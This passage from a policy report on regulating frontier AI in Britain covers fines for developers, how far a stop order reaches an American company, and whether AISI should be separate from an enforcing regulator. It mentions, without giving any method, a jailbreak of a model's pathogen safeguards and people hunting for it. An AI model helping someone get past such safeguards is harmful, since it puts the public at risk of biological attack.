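The Joint Committee on Human Rights wants "strong sanctions" for organisations that damage people's rights through their use of AI. Under the offences ControlAI proposes, a company that develops superintelligence could be fined £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, which matches Ofcom's maximum under the Online Safety Act. A developer with a turnover of £20 billion could be fined £2 billion, and a court could add about £2.7 million for each further day.

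Turnover is a poor basis for fining some AI companies. A laboratory that had raised billions from investors but sold nothing would face a maximum fine of only £18 million, and its daily fine, set at 5 per cent of turnover, would be zero. A fine based on research spending would be harder for such a company to ignore.

Individuals who commit the most serious offences could go to prison for life. This might make executives more careful, but a jury would have to be sure that the defendant had intended to develop superintelligence or had been reckless about the risk. That would involve judging disputed predictions about a technology that does not yet exist, so convictions would probably be rare. Failing to report an incident or refusing an inspection would be much easier to prove, so smaller penalties for these offences would be more useful to a regulator.

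After a conviction for a superintelligence offence, the court would have to order that the model's weights be forfeited and, normally, destroyed. Copies abroad would survive unless a foreign government helped.

Collecting a fine abroad is also difficult, because American courts generally don't enforce penalties imposed under another country's law. The regulator could pursue the developer's assets in Britain, and a company that wants to keep British customers would usually pay.

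The Joint Committee on Human Rights has complained that developers pass legal liability to their customers. Parliament could also make contract terms that do this unenforceable, which would give customers some protection even when the regulator took no action.

### An order to an American developer

The pathogen example from the start of this report can show how far a British order would reach. An American company plans to release the model worldwide in a week, despite AISI's warning about its safeguards. This time Britain has a frontier regulator, which orders the company not to supply the model in Britain for 30 days.

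The regulator's authority over an American company depends on how Parliament writes the law. If the duties apply to anyone who offers a model to people in Britain, as many of the duties Ofcom enforces do, they cover the company. Under ControlAI's bill they might not, because an offence requires a substantial part of the activity to happen in Britain. A company that trains and runs its model in the United States could argue that it does neither in Britain.

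If the law does apply, the developer will probably obey, because it has British customers and perhaps an office in London. It would block the new model for accounts with British addresses and leave the old one running.

Most British users would barely notice an order blocking a new model in Britain. They would keep using the previous model, and a few enthusiasts would use a VPN to reach the new one. Businesses would be more likely to care. A London software firm couldn't offer the new model's features, while its rival in Dublin could. An American supplier that had built the model into its accounting product would need to know whether the order covered that product too. Security teams might also lose a tool for finding flaws, so a good order would allow exceptions for them, with tighter safeguards.

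The developer loses some extra British revenue for a month, but it would lose more by delaying the launch everywhere, particularly if a competitor is about to release a similar model. Its cheapest course may be to launch on time in other countries and repair the safeguard for Britain. It would then have little reason not to use the repaired safeguard everywhere, so the British order may eventually make the model safer in other countries too.

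But in the weeks before that happens, a novice in any other country can use the weakness, and a pathogen made abroad could reach Britain within days. The order therefore gives British people very little protection from the danger that prompted it. It would protect them much better if, for example, the model encouraged vulnerable users to harm themselves. A national stop power works best when the harm falls on the model's own users, but frontier regulators are mostly meant to deal with harms that cross borders.

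The order could still help in other ways. The company might decide to delay the release worldwide to avoid headlines about Britain blocking its model. The EU's AI Office could ask for the same evidence and use its own powers, which cover a much larger market. The US government could also ask the company to wait, though it might instead object to a foreign government restricting an American product.

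If the regulator announces that the model can help with pathogens, people who want that help will start looking for the jailbreak, which they can do in any country where the model is available. The regulator could keep its reasons private for a few days while it persuades other governments and the developer to act together. It would have to tell the developer enough to fix the problem and respond to the regulator's case.

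If the developer appeals, the timing causes more trouble. If the tribunal suspends the order until it hears the case, the release goes ahead with the weakness in place. If it leaves the order in force and takes two months to decide, the 30 days will have ended before the developer learns whether the order was lawful. A hearing within a week, partly in private, would be fairer to both sides, but the regulator would need its evidence ready on the day it issued the order.

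The order would have no effect on an open-weight release, because British users could download the files from a foreign website and the developer could not block only Britain.

An order to Google DeepMind, which is based in London, could reach further because the regulator could visit its offices and stop work there. The strictest powers would therefore most affect the company that does the most in Britain. If these powers were much stricter than American rules, its parent company could move researchers or training elsewhere, and the regulator would lose some of its influence.

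### One body or two

Giving these powers to AISI would be the quickest way to create a regulator, because the institute already has the experts, testing software and relationships with developers. The Commons committee wants a separate regulator and says that AISI's voluntary cooperation and access to talent must be "protected and strengthened".

The argument for separating testing from enforcement is largely that developers would be less candid with an enforcer. Developers show AISI their prototypes because they want help finding weaknesses. If the same testers could use those weaknesses to block a launch, a company's lawyers would want to approve every conversation. A law could force the company to hand over the model, but it could not easily force an engineer to mention an unwritten suspicion. As an enforcer, AISI would also find it harder to get developers' help with voluntary good practice.

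Aviation has a similar arrangement. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch finds out why aircraft crash but does not assign blame, while the Civil Aviation Authority makes and enforces the rules. Pilots can be more open with investigators who cannot take away their licence. The comparison is imperfect because accident investigators publish their conclusions and usually start work after the damage has happened, whereas AISI works in private and before a release, when the regulator would most need AISI's findings.

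This makes the rules for sharing information more important than the number of bodies. If AISI told the regulator everything, separating the two would do little to encourage developers to be candid, since they would know that the regulator would learn whatever they told AISI. If AISI told the regulator nothing, the regulator would have to find the same weaknesses itself. Parliament could require AISI to pass on only serious weaknesses that the developer had not fixed by an agreed date before release. A company that fixed weaknesses promptly could then speak freely. In the Fable 5 case, AISI would have had to tell the regulator about its partial jailbreak before the launch if it judged the weakness serious, and someone with legal power would have had to decide whether a few more days of testing were worthwhile.

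A separate regulator would need some experts of its own, because officials who don't understand a test can't defend it before a tribunal. It would have to compete for them with AISI and the developers, who are hiring from the same small group. Losing even 20 senior specialists would be serious for an institute with slightly more than 100. If the regulator felt it had to repeat AISI's tests before issuing an order, the repeat tests could take up all the time before a model's release.

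The regulator could stay small by using AISI's testers and laboratories, much as courts use outside forensic scientists. It would employ perhaps a dozen technical staff to question the results, along with lawyers and inspectors. AISI would have to keep records good enough for a legal hearing, and its researchers might have to give evidence against a company they hoped to work with again. AISI would then lose some of the companies' goodwill, which separating it from the regulator was supposed to protect, though it would lose less than if it issued the orders itself.

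A separate body would also avoid a conflict of interest. After the July incident, AISI investigated its own conduct before METR's planned review. If the institute had also been the regulator, it would have had to decide whether to penalise itself for tests it had designed. A separate regulator could have investigated AISI as it would OpenAI or Anthropic, and set the same containment rules for all three.
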